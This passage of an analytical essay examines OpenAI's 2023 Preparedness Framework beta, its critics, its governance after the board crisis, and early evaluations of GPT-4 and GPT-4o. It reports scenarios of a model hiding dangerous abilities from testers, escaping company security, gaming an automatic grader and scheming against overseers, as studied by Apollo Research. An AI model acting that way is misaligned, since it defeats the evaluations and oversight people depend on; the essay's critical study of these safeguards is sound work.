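The high pre-mitigation level in cybersecurity triggers the security rule, so OpenAI has to protect the model against theft however well the safeguards work. After mitigation no category is above medium, so OpenAI may release the model and continue to develop it. No category is critical, so OpenAI does not need evidence that the model is aligned.

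Now suppose the safeguards turn out to be weaker than the team thought, and the post-mitigation level in cybersecurity is high instead of medium. OpenAI cannot deploy the model, despite the good results in the other three categories. The security requirement stays the same because the pre-mitigation level has not changed. The framework allows development at post-mitigation levels up to high, so that can continue. OpenAI can train the model further, strengthen its safeguards and test again, and it can release the model if cybersecurity falls to medium.

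If a model were rated critical in cybersecurity before mitigation and high after it, OpenAI still could not release the model but could continue developing it. OpenAI would also need the alignment evidence. The rules would require OpenAI to stop making the model more capable only if the post-mitigation level were critical as well.

### Pass marks left blank

OpenAI had not published the figures for deciding whether a test result meant medium or high risk. Its sample scorecard describes the kind of tests it had in mind. In one, cybersecurity professionals search misconfigured web servers for flaws, and the model rates low if its help leads them to find less than "X%" more flaws. In another, scientists with doctorates write instructions for developing a biological agent, some with only a search engine and some with a GPT model too. The team compares how accurate, complete and innovative the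 results are. A separate test does the same with undergraduates. Other tests measure whether a model can buy server space, complete paid freelance jobs or persuade OpenAI's own employees to copy its weights.

In the sample tests, letters stand in for nearly all the numbers, and OpenAI noted that every detail was only illustrative. Stein-Perlman considered the tests simple but on the right track, and concluded that a company could hardly be "adopting" a framework with no final tests and no real scorecard. The written definitions also left room for interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* argues that reasonable people will disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon looks like.

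The harshest criticism concerned the biology tests. Mowshowitz described a thread in which a biologist named Gunn called the proposed process nonsense, apparently written without any scientist's help. Mowshowitz thought this was too severe, since OpenAI had not meant the samples as instructions a laboratory could follow. Akash credited OpenAI for including the samples, because they gave readers a concrete idea of what it intended to measure.

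Leaving numbers out was also defensible in a first draft. The science of testing was young, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that developers might tick boxes that had quickly become obsolete instead of using their judgement. But without numbers, the baselines were less strict in December 2023 than they looked, because OpenAI had committed not to release a model above medium while still being able to decide where medium ended.

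Adding numbers to the tests would still not have connected OpenAI's risk levels to its definition of catastrophic risk, because it defined catastrophe by financial damage and lives lost, and the levels by what a model can do. SaferAI proposed linking the two through scenarios, such as an employee leaking a trained model that a terrorist then uses to create a disease that kills 1% of the population. Experts would estimate the likelihood and harm of each scenario. SaferAI conceded that the first estimates would be rough but expected them to improve with practice, as they had in the nuclear industry. OpenAI could then have stated how much risk it would accept, which it had not done publicly.

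### Whether the thresholds were too high

On the day of publication, Stein-Perlman called it a good day for AI safety. A day later he withdrew most of his praise because he had come to think that a system could quite plausibly kill everyone without reaching the critical level in any category. He thought this would be a fatal flaw in such a framework, and he invited counterarguments.

A reader of his post offered one, suggesting that, apart from autonomy, "high" seemed to mean the ability of an effective human professional and "critical" an ability beyond any human. The world already has many skilled professionals and has survived. But this reasoning is weaker for software that anyone can run in thousands of copies. OpenAI itself made this point about persuasion, saying that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a person's effort, whereas a model can produce it at almost no cost.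 The same reader thought the "high" threshold for persuasion was too high, since few people can sway a whole country. A skilled politician with a good speechwriter would have been a better comparison.

Mowshowitz focused on the gap between high and critical, which he thought was often very small. In the weapons category, a model is rated high if it can help someone who has taken an introductory biology course, and critical if it can help anyone. He argued that billions of people could complete that course in six months with a capable model as a tutor. He saw just as little difference between enabling an expert to create a new threat and enabling them to create a highly dangerous one. In cybersecurity, he objected that one test for critical required a model to be able to break into *all* software projects, when a substantial percentage would be alarming enough.

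OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards for high and critical models take time to prepare. If a model can pass from one level to the other in a single round of training, the company may not have that time, so its forecasts have to be right.

Rating each category separately can also miss risks that arise from several categories together, and no single threshold can fix this. SaferAI pointed out that a model just below the limit in every category could be more dangerous than one slightly over the limit in only one. OpenAI recognised that the categories were likely to interact. A persuasive model that was also good at hacking could trick an employee into revealing a password and then use it. But the baselines applied to each category alone, so OpenAI could release a model that scored just short of high in all four.

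### What could count as a safeguard

The framework's value depended heavily on how OpenAI lowered a model's score. In a comment that Akash credited to John Wentworth, a reader of Stein-Perlman's post imagined the company training a model against OpenAI's own tests until it stopped giving the bad answers. This would lower the score, but might only make the dangerous ability harder to detect. If OpenAI meant to do that, Wentworth thought, the framework would probably be worse than having no safety plan, because it would give false reassurance.

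SaferAI described a version of this in more detail, in which a model crosses a threshold during training and the developer goes back to the last saved copy, changes something such as the mix of training data, and continues until the model passes. This favours whatever training method is best at passing the test. In the worst case, it could favour a model that hides its abilities from its testers. SaferAI preferred techniques that remove dangerous knowledge from a model altogether, or forecasts accurate enough for developers to build in safeguards from the start of training, though it admitted that both needed more research.

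Other readers thought the danger depended on the test and the safeguard. One replied that some tests are hard to cheat. If skilled attackers try to misuse the protected model and fail, this reader said, that is good evidence of safety even when the protection is crude. Another suggested removing much of the biological literature from the training data, which a later model could not easily undo. These replies answer Wentworth only if OpenAI uses such methods, and the beta did not commit it to any of them. Akash asked the company to name safeguards that would be good enough, or to admit that it did not yet know any.

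In OpenAI's sample scorecard, for example, a hypothetical model's persuasion rating falls from medium to low because safeguards make it less convincing on political subjects. Mowshowitz observed that if the model had only learned to refuse political requests, it would be just as persuasive on every other subject.

The beta does single out restricting release to trusted parties as a safeguard for a model rated high, in brackets after the deployment rule. In the invented example, OpenAI might offer the model only to vetted security companies, count that as a mitigation and rate the remaining risk medium. Mowshowitz thought this could work for weapons and perhaps for cybersecurity, where the main danger comes from who gets hold of the model. He did not think it would work for persuasion or autonomy unless the customers were very few and the precautions very strict, because in those categories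 the model itself may be the danger.

Limiting access to approved customers also fits awkwardly with the scoring. OpenAI was to find the post-mitigation level by running the same tests on the model with safeguards in place, but restricting who can use a model does not change its test results. The company would have to lower the level by judgement, and it gave no rule for how trustworthy a customer had to be or how far careful selection could lower the level.

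### Stopping at critical

Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the development rule. He argued that OpenAI should not be allowed to count its safeguards at all at the critical risk level, because a model that can hack any computer or persuade almost anyone is dangerous even during training, and nobody knows that the training process is safe. He wanted the company to stop before it had a critical model, as soon as further work might plausibly produce one.

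The Federation of American Scientists found a contradiction in the framework. A model can be rated critical in autonomy if it is able to escape OpenAI's current security, yet the rule allows development to continue if other safeguards bring the risk down to high. A model that can escape OpenAI's security can also escape those safeguards. The federation wanted OpenAI not to train or possess a model anywhere near that threshold.

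The beta partly addresses this problem. It requires safeguards to be in place by the time a model reaches critical, and OpenAI promised to continue development only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that it was safe to do so. The escape threshold also depends on current security, so better security could bring a model back under it. But these protections again depend on the forecast if a model might escape before anyone noticed that it could.

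### Use inside the company

In another footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as the ways of "releasing a technology for external impact". Stein-Perlman inferred that the deployment rule did not apply to models the company used only internally, whereas Anthropic's policy counted internal use as deployment. On this reading, OpenAI's staff could use the hypothetical model with high cybersecurity risk after mitigation, but the company could not release it to customers.

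For Akash, the most serious case was autonomy. A model rated high in that category can do new machine-learning work on a real codebase, so OpenAI's engineers could use it to build its successor. He saw a substantial chance that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. OpenAI agreed that such a model would immediately speed up AI research, but reasoned that it had not yet shown it could keep improving itself and would still be short of computing power and other resources. That is a reason to think the model would not start runaway self-improvement on its own, but it does not address the possibility that people working with the model would reach the critical level much sooner than they expected.

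Internal use had some limits. A high pre-mitigation level triggered the security rule, which might have limited access to named staff. The development rule would also apply if the model reached the critical level. But OpenAI did not restrict what those staff could use a high-level model for, and Akash asked it either to lower the autonomy threshold or to explain how it would prevent uncontrolled improvement.

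The definition was also unclear about Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. Stein-Perlman worried that if OpenAI had to share its models with Microsoft, and Microsoft could release them, even a perfect framework would not prevent the release of a dangerous model. A reader replied that the companies' agreement ended at AGI, but someone pointed out in a further comment that a model might become dangerous enough to threaten humanity before it met the definition of AGI. In the beta, OpenAI did not mention the two companies' Deployment Safety Board or explain what would happen if a model passed one review and failed the other.

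## Who decides under the framework, and whether the board crisis shaped it

The beta let OpenAI decide where medium risk ended and high risk began, so its strictness depended heavily on who at the company made that decision. Under its governance section, the Preparedness team tests models and reports on them, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends action, Leadership decides, and the board of directors may overrule the decision. Much of the press linked the board's power to the crisis of the previous month.

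### One decision, step by step

OpenAI illustrated the process with an invented model that has just finished training and proves very good at persuading people. The decision goes through these stages:

1. The Preparedness team rates the model high for persuasion before mitigation. It puts the rating and the test evidence in its monthly report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, Leadership and the board.
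2. The group's chair accepts the evidence. The high rating triggers the deployment and security baselines. The likely thieves here include foreign disinformation groups.
3. The Preparedness team asks other teams which safeguards would work and draws up a plan. The group agrees, and its chair sends the case to Leadership, with all the documents going to the board as well.
4. Leadership agrees that the rating should be high and accepts the plan.
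5. The directors do not overrule Leadership.
6. The group works with the Preparedness and Security teams to put the protections in place. Repeated tests show that the risk is still high without safeguards but medium with them. Outside auditors confirm this, and OpenAI clears the model for release.

Real cases were to follow the same process. The chair had to send Leadership a draft of possible next steps, with the reasons for them. These could include a new rating on the scorecard, faster security work, or a change to the framework itself.

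OpenAI's descriptions differ slightly on how the board learns of a problem. In the beta, the Preparedness team's monthly report goes to the directors, among others, so they can read the testers' findings before the advisory group has added its own view. In the web summary OpenAI published the same day, the group reviews all reports and then sends them to Leadership and the board at the same time. Madry gave Bloomberg an account close to the second version, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore. He said his team would report to the group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board.

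Everyone agrees in both of the beta's examples, on persuasion and cybersecurity. If the Preparedness team and the chair instead rated a model high, but Leadership thought the evidence supported only medium, the medium rating would stand unless the directors reversed it. The chair's recommendation does not bind Leadership, and the beta has Leadership approve changes to the scorecard. Leadership therefore has the final say within the company on whether a model is high-risk. With a medium rating, OpenAI could release the model without breaking the deployment rule.

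### Where the power lies

In the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone they designate. OpenAI attached the decision-making power to the office, so a new chief executive would take it over without a change to the text. If the beta had been in force in November 2023, the power would have passed from Altman to Murati, then to Shear, and back to Altman within two weeks.

Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, in consultation with the board. Membership rotates yearly, although Leadership may reappoint people for continuity. The chair alone makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI wanted the group to recommend safeguards that were as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety. It described pausing development or deployment as a last resort that might still be necessary.

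The beta does not name the group's members. The article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that OpenAI did not name them in the revised framework of April 2025 either. Madry said in his December talk that the group would include people from product and research as well as the three safety teams. Product staff know how customers use a model, but they also have an interest in releasing it.

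A member of Madry's audience objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees would have a clear selection bias. Madry agreed that people with similar experiences fall into groupthink, but said the group was meant to guide the company's internal governance and could still take outside advice. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, also thought the group should have some external members.

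Leadership may even decide without the group. OpenAI stated this explicitly so that the group could not "filibuster", meaning block a decision by prolonging its review. The rule is useful in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could be dangerous, but OpenAI did not restrict it to emergencies, so Leadership could also use it to approve an ordinary release.

Mowshowitz's biggest worry about the structure was its lack of vetoes. He would have required all four parties to approve a potentially risky release, or further development past a checkpoint, and would have let each of them stop everything in an emergency. He compared the structure to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers could advise against but not prevent. Four vetoes would let one overcautious party hold up a harmless product. Mowshowitz answered that the parties should leave reasonable decisions to Leadership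 and could disagree without using their vetoes.

Some early coverage made the beta sound closer to his proposal than it is. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) is wrong, because neither the Preparedness team nor the advisory group can block anything. The article itself correctly states that the board has the power to overrule Altman.

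The directors can review decisions, demand reports and information, reverse a decision, and order a different course of action. But if they do nothing, Leadership's decision stands. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft needed approval from the older Deployment Safety Board before they deployed a model. The beta also has no waiting period for the directors to study a decision before the company acts on it. They could order OpenAI to withdraw a model after release, but by then people might already have used it to do harm.

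The directors could block work on a model, and they could also overrule a decision to stop work and order the company to go ahead. Many articles called the board's power a veto, which covers only the first power. Mowshowitz noticed this symmetry and would have preferred a process in which halting was easier than proceeding.

### Audits, drills and the fast track

In the beta, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard tests and the safeguards, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. The advisory group would decide how often, and Leadership or the board could request an audit. OpenAI set no minimum frequency. In both of its examples, it added the condition that "qualified and effective auditors can be found", which was a fair concern in 2023. In his talk, Madry called auditing a nascent field that OpenAI was trying to help build.

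Safety drills rehearse the response to an emergency that develops too fast for the usual process. The group is to call for them, and the recommended minimum is once a year. OpenAI wanted staff to practise their default responses until they had "muscle memory". It also wanted to test whether those responses would hold up under pressure from the company's business and culture. Few companies admit in a safety document that their own commercial interests could distort their reaction to a crisis. The beta does not describe what a drill should contain or require OpenAI to publish the results.

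For a severe risk that develops quickly, the Preparedness team can request a fast track. The advisory group then handles the report urgently, and its chair arranges any immediate response with Leadership. OpenAI set no deadline for this and did not mention the board in the fast-track rule, although the directors' general powers still apply. A danger does not have to be immediate to qualify, since the team in the cybersecurity example requests a fast track for one that is six months away.

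OpenAI also promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models around their release. All these measures follow the standard decision process, in which the chair recommends, Leadership decides and the board can overrule. This gives Leadership a large say in how strictly others check its own decisions. The directors' right to request an audit is therefore important, because it lets them test what the staff tell them.

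Publishing the monthly reports would have let outsiders do some of this checking. Madry told his audience that OpenAI planned to release at least some versions of them, without sensitive details about what its models could do. The beta contains no such commitment, and Mowshowitz thought adding one would have improved it.

### Did the crisis produce the power to reverse?

OpenAI published the beta 19 days after Altman's formal return, and journalists connected the two. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) described the board's power to overrule the CEO as "another sign" that the company was empowering its directors. Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* said the power reflected the recent upheaval. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* presented the whole framework as the work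 of a company "retrenching" after a leadership shake-up. Axios, which had interviewed Madry, reported that OpenAI was trying to improve its governance after Altman's firing and rehiring, but did not attribute that link to him.

The claim can be tested against OpenAI's public descriptions of the policy. In the earliest, its 26 October announcement, OpenAI promised a governance structure but did not mention the board, the chief executive or an advisory group.

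On 6 December, a week after Altman's return, Madry submitted a statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between US senators and people who work on AI. In the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he wrote that the company was "currently developing" the framework and listed its five elements: tracking risk, looking for unknown unknowns, setting safety baselines, giving the Preparedness team the practical work, and creating an advisory body. The beta version of the framework opens with the same five elements in the same order, often in the same words.

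But the fifth element changed. In the Senate statement, the advisory body brings together expertise from across the company "to inform safety decisions". In the matching sentence of the beta, the group prepares OpenAI's "leadership and Board of Directors" for the decisions they need to make.

Madry's talk, dated 9 December, falls between the two. He said that OpenAI was putting the "finishing touches" to the framework and that the whole company had helped shape its rules on governance. When someone asked about reporting mechanisms, he said his team would report monthly to the advisory body and leadership. In the beta, the same monthly report also goes to the board.

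| Date in 2023 | Description | Who decides | The board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI's announcement | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| 6 December | Madry's Senate statement | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| 9 December | Madry's talk | Not stated; the advisory group makes recommendations | Not mentioned |
| 18 December | The beta | Leadership | Receives the reports and may reverse decisions |

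This sequence is consistent with OpenAI having added the board to the framework late, after the crisis and perhaps in the last nine days before publication. But it is far from proof, because OpenAI has not published the drafts and Madry may have just left the board out of two short descriptions.

Madry's Senate statement mentions neither the board nor Leadership, so the board is not the only decision-maker missing from it. It also omits the audits, drills and fast track, all of which he described three days later. The closest counterpart to his list is OpenAI's own summary at the front of the beta, which mentions the board but not its power to reverse decisions. That power appears only in the governance section and the examples. Since OpenAI omitted it from a summary of the finished document, Madry could have omitted it from a summary of a draft that already contained it. His answer about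 the monthly reports is slightly better evidence because he named the recipients, but he was speaking off the cuff, and the questioner had really wanted to know how people outside OpenAI could report a problem.

The timing also does little to show whether the crisis shaped the framework. Both of Madry's descriptions date from after the crisis, so comparing them with the beta can show only what OpenAI might have added in December. Of the four, only the October announcement predates the dismissal, and it is too general to show what OpenAI then intended for the board.

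The strongest reason for doubt is that the directors already had ultimate authority. Since they could dismiss Altman, they could also have told him not to release a model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* reflected this by saying the directors could "still" overrule him, whereas SiliconANGLE wrote that the plan would *give* them a veto.

Putting the board's power to reverse decisions in writing could still make a practical difference. Mowshowitz welcomed it because it gave the directors options short of firing the chief executive, their most drastic power, which they had used in November and nearly destroyed the company. Under the beta framework, they could reverse a single decision about one model and cite a published rule that allowed it.

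The rule on giving the board information fits the crisis better than the board's power to reverse decisions does. Toner said the old board's complaint was that Altman withheld or misrepresented information, and under the beta the directors receive documents without having to ask for them. Gizmodo also connected this rule to the crisis. The monthly report would help against withholding, since it does not depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell the board, but it would help less against misrepresentation because the people who write it work for him. The directors are also entitled only to "appropriate" documentation, and OpenAI allowed itself to redact records to keep research compartmentalised, without making clear whether the directors would see the full versions.

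OpenAI did not mention the crisis in the beta. It based the directors' role on the board's position as "the ultimate governing body of OpenAI" and said they needed the documents for oversight. OpenAI (2025) later said, in equally general terms, that it created the advisory group to provide "structured oversight and decision making". So soon after the crisis, OpenAI had reason to avoid presenting its safety policy as a fix, so its silence is weak evidence either way. The crisis probably did more to make OpenAI spell out the board's power and feature it in the web summary than to create that power.

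### Whether the directors would use it

Several observers doubted that the three directors in office when OpenAI published the beta would stand up to Altman. Gizmodo called them "big fans" of his, in contrast to the advocates of AI safety who had left, but D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman a month before the beta. Gizmodo more convincingly pointed out that the staff and Microsoft had shown they would rather leave OpenAI than work without Altman. Directors who blocked an important product would have to consider whether the staff and Microsoft would threaten to leave again.

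Specialists on corporate boards who spoke to Fortune (2023) a week after the settlement were not convinced that OpenAI's governance was back on track. KION reported widespread criticism of the interim board's lack of diversity, and said some critics thought lawmakers should not rely on a company to regulate itself. Changing the board would not answer that last objection, because every party in the framework's decision-making chain belongs to OpenAI.

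Madry was more confident. In a Washington Post interview, reprinted in the Indianapolis Business Journal as *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, he said he believed the board took AI's risks seriously despite the "turbulence" at the top. He was not a neutral judge, because he had resigned when the previous board dismissed Altman and was now presenting the company's new policy.

Mowshowitz asked how OpenAI would make sure that the directors felt able to use their power, and how they could defer to Leadership enough but not too much. The second question is harder for directors without technical knowledge. They would receive a monthly report on what a model could do, interpreted by a group that Leadership had appointed, and would have to decide when to distrust it. When three new outside directors joined the board in March 2024, Mowshowitz wrote that, as far as he could tell,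 they had no technical understanding of AI. But he also saw no strong ties between them and Altman, and concluded that Altman would not obviously control this board in another crisis.

Altman rejoined the board that month. Until then, the person making Leadership's decisions had not been on the board that could reverse them. The beta does not require the chief executive to abstain when the board reviews his decision.

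In September 2024, OpenAI gave a committee of directors the more specific power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the committee still oversaw safety at the for-profit company two years later, when Paul Christiano, a founding figure in alignment research, joined it.

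## Early tests under the framework: the biology study and GPT-4o, 2024

Six weeks after publishing the beta, OpenAI released a study of whether GPT-4 could help someone plan a biological attack. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o, its first major new model since the framework. Madry led the Preparedness team during both sets of tests and moved to other work in July.

### Whether GPT-4 helped with biological threats

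The study followed a design from the beta's sample scorecard, comparing people with and without a GPT model. OpenAI described it in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, served as controls and could use only the internet and what they already knew. The other half also had GPT-4.

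Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. The students with model access used the ordinary GPT-4. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions, and worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones.

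An outside expert with a doctorate in virology scored the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores. An accurate answer included all the key steps, a complete one included the practical details needed to carry them out, and an innovative one took a new approach. OpenAI also timed the participants and asked them how hard they found each task.

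Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI warned that the completeness gain might partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers, since people who search the web do not write down everything they find. It found that GPT-4 neither improved innovation nor saved time. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes, whereas in OpenAI's earlier tests GPT-4 had sometimes shortened research by several hours.

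None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran, so chance could plausibly explain them. OpenAI had tested each measure, task and group separately, and with that many tests, a few apparent effects are likely to arise by luck. The method it used, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests rises. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had examined only that measure and left out the correction.

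OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. These differences were not significant either, but each of the four groups had only 25 people, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study this small could detect only very large effects.

That is a drawback in a test meant to serve as a "tripwire", OpenAI's word for a result that signals the need for caution. Standard statistics guard mainly against false alarms, but OpenAI pointed out that with a dangerous model, a missed danger may do far more harm. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was inconclusive. It also concluded that access to the research version *may* help experts find information about biological threats. This went further than a separate study by Mouton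 and colleagues, which had found that language models did not increase access to such information.

The study could have understated the danger, because participants worked alone in sessions of at most five hours, GPT-4 had no web browser or data-analysis tools, and some students spent time trying to get round its refusals. It could also have overstated the danger, because the experts' model was not available to the public and making a weapon takes much more than finding instructions. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material could be found with a quick search. Since biological terrorism has still been rare, the company suspected that laboratory access and practical skill were the real obstacles.

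OpenAI did not convert the result into a risk level for GPT-4. Under the beta framework, a model is rated low in this category if it is about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium if it gives existing experts "meaningfully improved assistance". Experts had the larger accuracy gain, so the rating would have depended on whether 0.88 points was meaningful. OpenAI now had real measurements in place of the sample scorecard's letters, but it wrote that setting a threshold for a meaningful gain required more research.

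OpenAI has since come to see biological risk as much more serious. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company expected some successors of its o3 reasoning model to reach the high level. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

### The Preparedness Challenge

Under the beta, the team also had to look for dangers outside the four categories. The Preparedness Challenge, an ideas competition that OpenAI had opened in October 2023, became part of that search and drew hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. OpenAI judged them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage. The winners' topics included using AI to set off a financial crisis, interfere with patients' medicine doses or disrupt flights by radio.

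Roughly 70% of the competition's entrants stressed persuasion, citing dangers such as online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. Few of the winning entries that OpenAI listed were mainly about persuasion, perhaps because common ideas scored badly for uniqueness. The 70% figure reflects entrants' worries and doesn't measure how persuasive the models were. OpenAI said it was already studying that question, and persuasion was later GPT-4o's highest-rated category.

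### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o works with text, images, video and sound. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, at first with text output only, and said it scored no higher than medium in any category. OpenAI did not publish the results behind that statement until August.

In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had to fit the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

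OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He said this was enough to complete them but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

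The two sides therefore agreed on the most important fact, that testing took a single week, but disagreed about how much this mattered. The critics did not claim that GPT-4o was dangerous. The newspaper reported that employees had expected it to pass but were dismayed to see the new process treated as an afterthought.

The representative's account of the preparations makes the week look less careless. He had seen in April that time would be short and raised it with company leaders, including Murati. In the weeks before the launch, his team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He and the leaders also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

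The fallback gave OpenAI an alternative to releasing a model that had failed. It also suggests that the leaders meant to launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatthe tests found, and that the testers could more easily influence which version came out than when. The Preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates. He had resigned in February, so his account is at most evidence about earlier releases. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities when he resigned days after the launch. His complaint is closer in time to these tests but was not only about them.

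### The levels in the system card

On 8 August, OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), with a level for each category:

| Category | Level | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each of 172 hacking-competition tasks, GPT-4o completed 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | A comparison of people with and without GPT-4o, shown as a graph; 69% on an automated test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting |
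| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Text beat professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons but not overall; voice did not beat humans |
| Model autonomy | Low | No success in 100 attempts at tasks needed for self-replication, though it completed some of the steps |

The persuasion result made GPT-4o a medium-risk model overall. Since these were levels before mitigation, it was within the deployment limit even without safeguards.

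The persuasion rating came from two studies. In the first, OpenAI measured how much articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. In the second, which tested voice, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Recorded clips from GPT-4o shifted opinion 78% as much as human recordings did, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI then played the participants clips arguing the opposite view, to limit any lasting influence.

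OpenAI set its thresholds before seeing the results, which protects against changing them afterwards, but it did not state them in the card. It seems to have asked whether GPT-4o was *more* persuasive than people. The beta framework's wording is easier to satisfy, since it rates a model medium if its persuasiveness is "comparable" to a typical opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. On that wording, text that roughly matched professional writers would be clearly medium instead of borderline, and one could argue that the voice results were medium too. This made no difference to the launch, but using a higher bar than the written one could matter at the next level up, where the rating decides whether OpenAI can release a model.

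For biology, OpenAI repeated the design of its January study with a third group. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse requests. Stein-Perlman, who had criticised the beta in December, discussed the results in a forum post also titled *GPT-4o system card*. He concluded from OpenAI's graph that the model clearly improved people's results, and noted that OpenAI had not said so. He was also puzzled that novices did about as well as experts.

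A clear improvement would not by itself make the low rating wrong, because medium requires meaningful help for experts in creating a threat, and higher scores on written questions may not amount to that. But low requires the model to be only about as useful as existing resources, which is hard to reconcile with a clear improvement over the internet. OpenAI wrote only that GPT-4o did not advance these capabilities enough to reach medium, and gave no number for "enough". The published tests covered biology but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the beta's sample scorecard includes in the same category.

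The autonomy rating has stronger evidence behind it. GPT-4o often completed single steps, such as logging into a remote machine, but then lost time on simple mistakes. OpenAI checked the work by hand and found that a few attempts had satisfied the automatic grader without completing the real task. The coding results were more mixed. According to the web version of the card, GPT-4o solved 63% of the problems from OpenAI's research coding interview at the first attempt, and 95% when allowed 100 attempts at each. OpenAI evidently decided that GPT-4o was not reliable enough at coding for the medium level, but did not explain how it weighed the interview score.

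### Outside testers and the Safety Advisory Group

More than 100 external red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024 by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Together they spoke 45 languages, and they worked in four phases, the first with ten people testing an unfinished model. OpenAI used their findings to build further tests. Much of the work concerned voice, including the risk that the model would imitate someone without permission. Testing continued after the text launch because OpenAI had held back the voice features.

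OpenAI brought in two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, only after it had released the text version. METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, gave GPT-4o problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (86 in the PDF of the system card, 77 in the web version). OpenAI summarised the result in the PDF as no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the abilities a model would need to scheme, meaning to game its overseers to reach a goal. It judged GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though it had made only a modest effort to draw out the model's full ability.

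In his post, Stein-Perlman welcomed the publication of all this. He called the outside tests better than nothing, but thought evaluation before deployment would have been much better. METR and Apollo did their tests too late to influence the decision to release the model in May. If either had found something serious, OpenAI would have had to restrict or withdraw a model that people were already using.

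After reviewing the results, the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. OpenAI added in the web version that the group had also reviewed the mitigations. OpenAI did not disclose when the group met or whether anyone disagreed.

### What OpenAI did, clause by clause

OpenAI met the requirement to evaluate GPT-4o before release. It said in the card that it had tested the model throughout training and made a "final sweep" before launch, and the critics in The Washington Post accepted that the tests took place. The week they complained about was probably that final sweep, since the team had already tested an earlier version. The beta framework sets no minimum length for testing, so a rushed week did not break the rule.

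Public evidence does not show whether OpenAI also followed the beta's doubling rule during training, because the card does not give the dates of the tests or the computing power used between them. It is also unclear which of the results published in August OpenAI already had when it launched the model in May.

**It is unclear whether OpenAI updated its scorecard regularly.** The newspaper described the Safety Advisory Group as receiving a scorecard of risks, so OpenAI had one in some form. The beta requires the Preparedness team to update it frequently and to show risk levels before and after mitigation. In August, nearly eight months after the beta, OpenAI published a single set of levels for one model, which doesn't show how often staff revised the internal version.

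Stein-Perlman had complained before August that OpenAI was not publishing its scorecard or evaluations. The criticism of its openness was fair, but the delay did not breach the beta. OpenAI had promised there to make reports and decisions visible to the board and within the company, but not to publish the scorecard. In December, Madry had spoken of releasing some of the monthly reports, but only as a plan. OpenAI linked the card to the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023.

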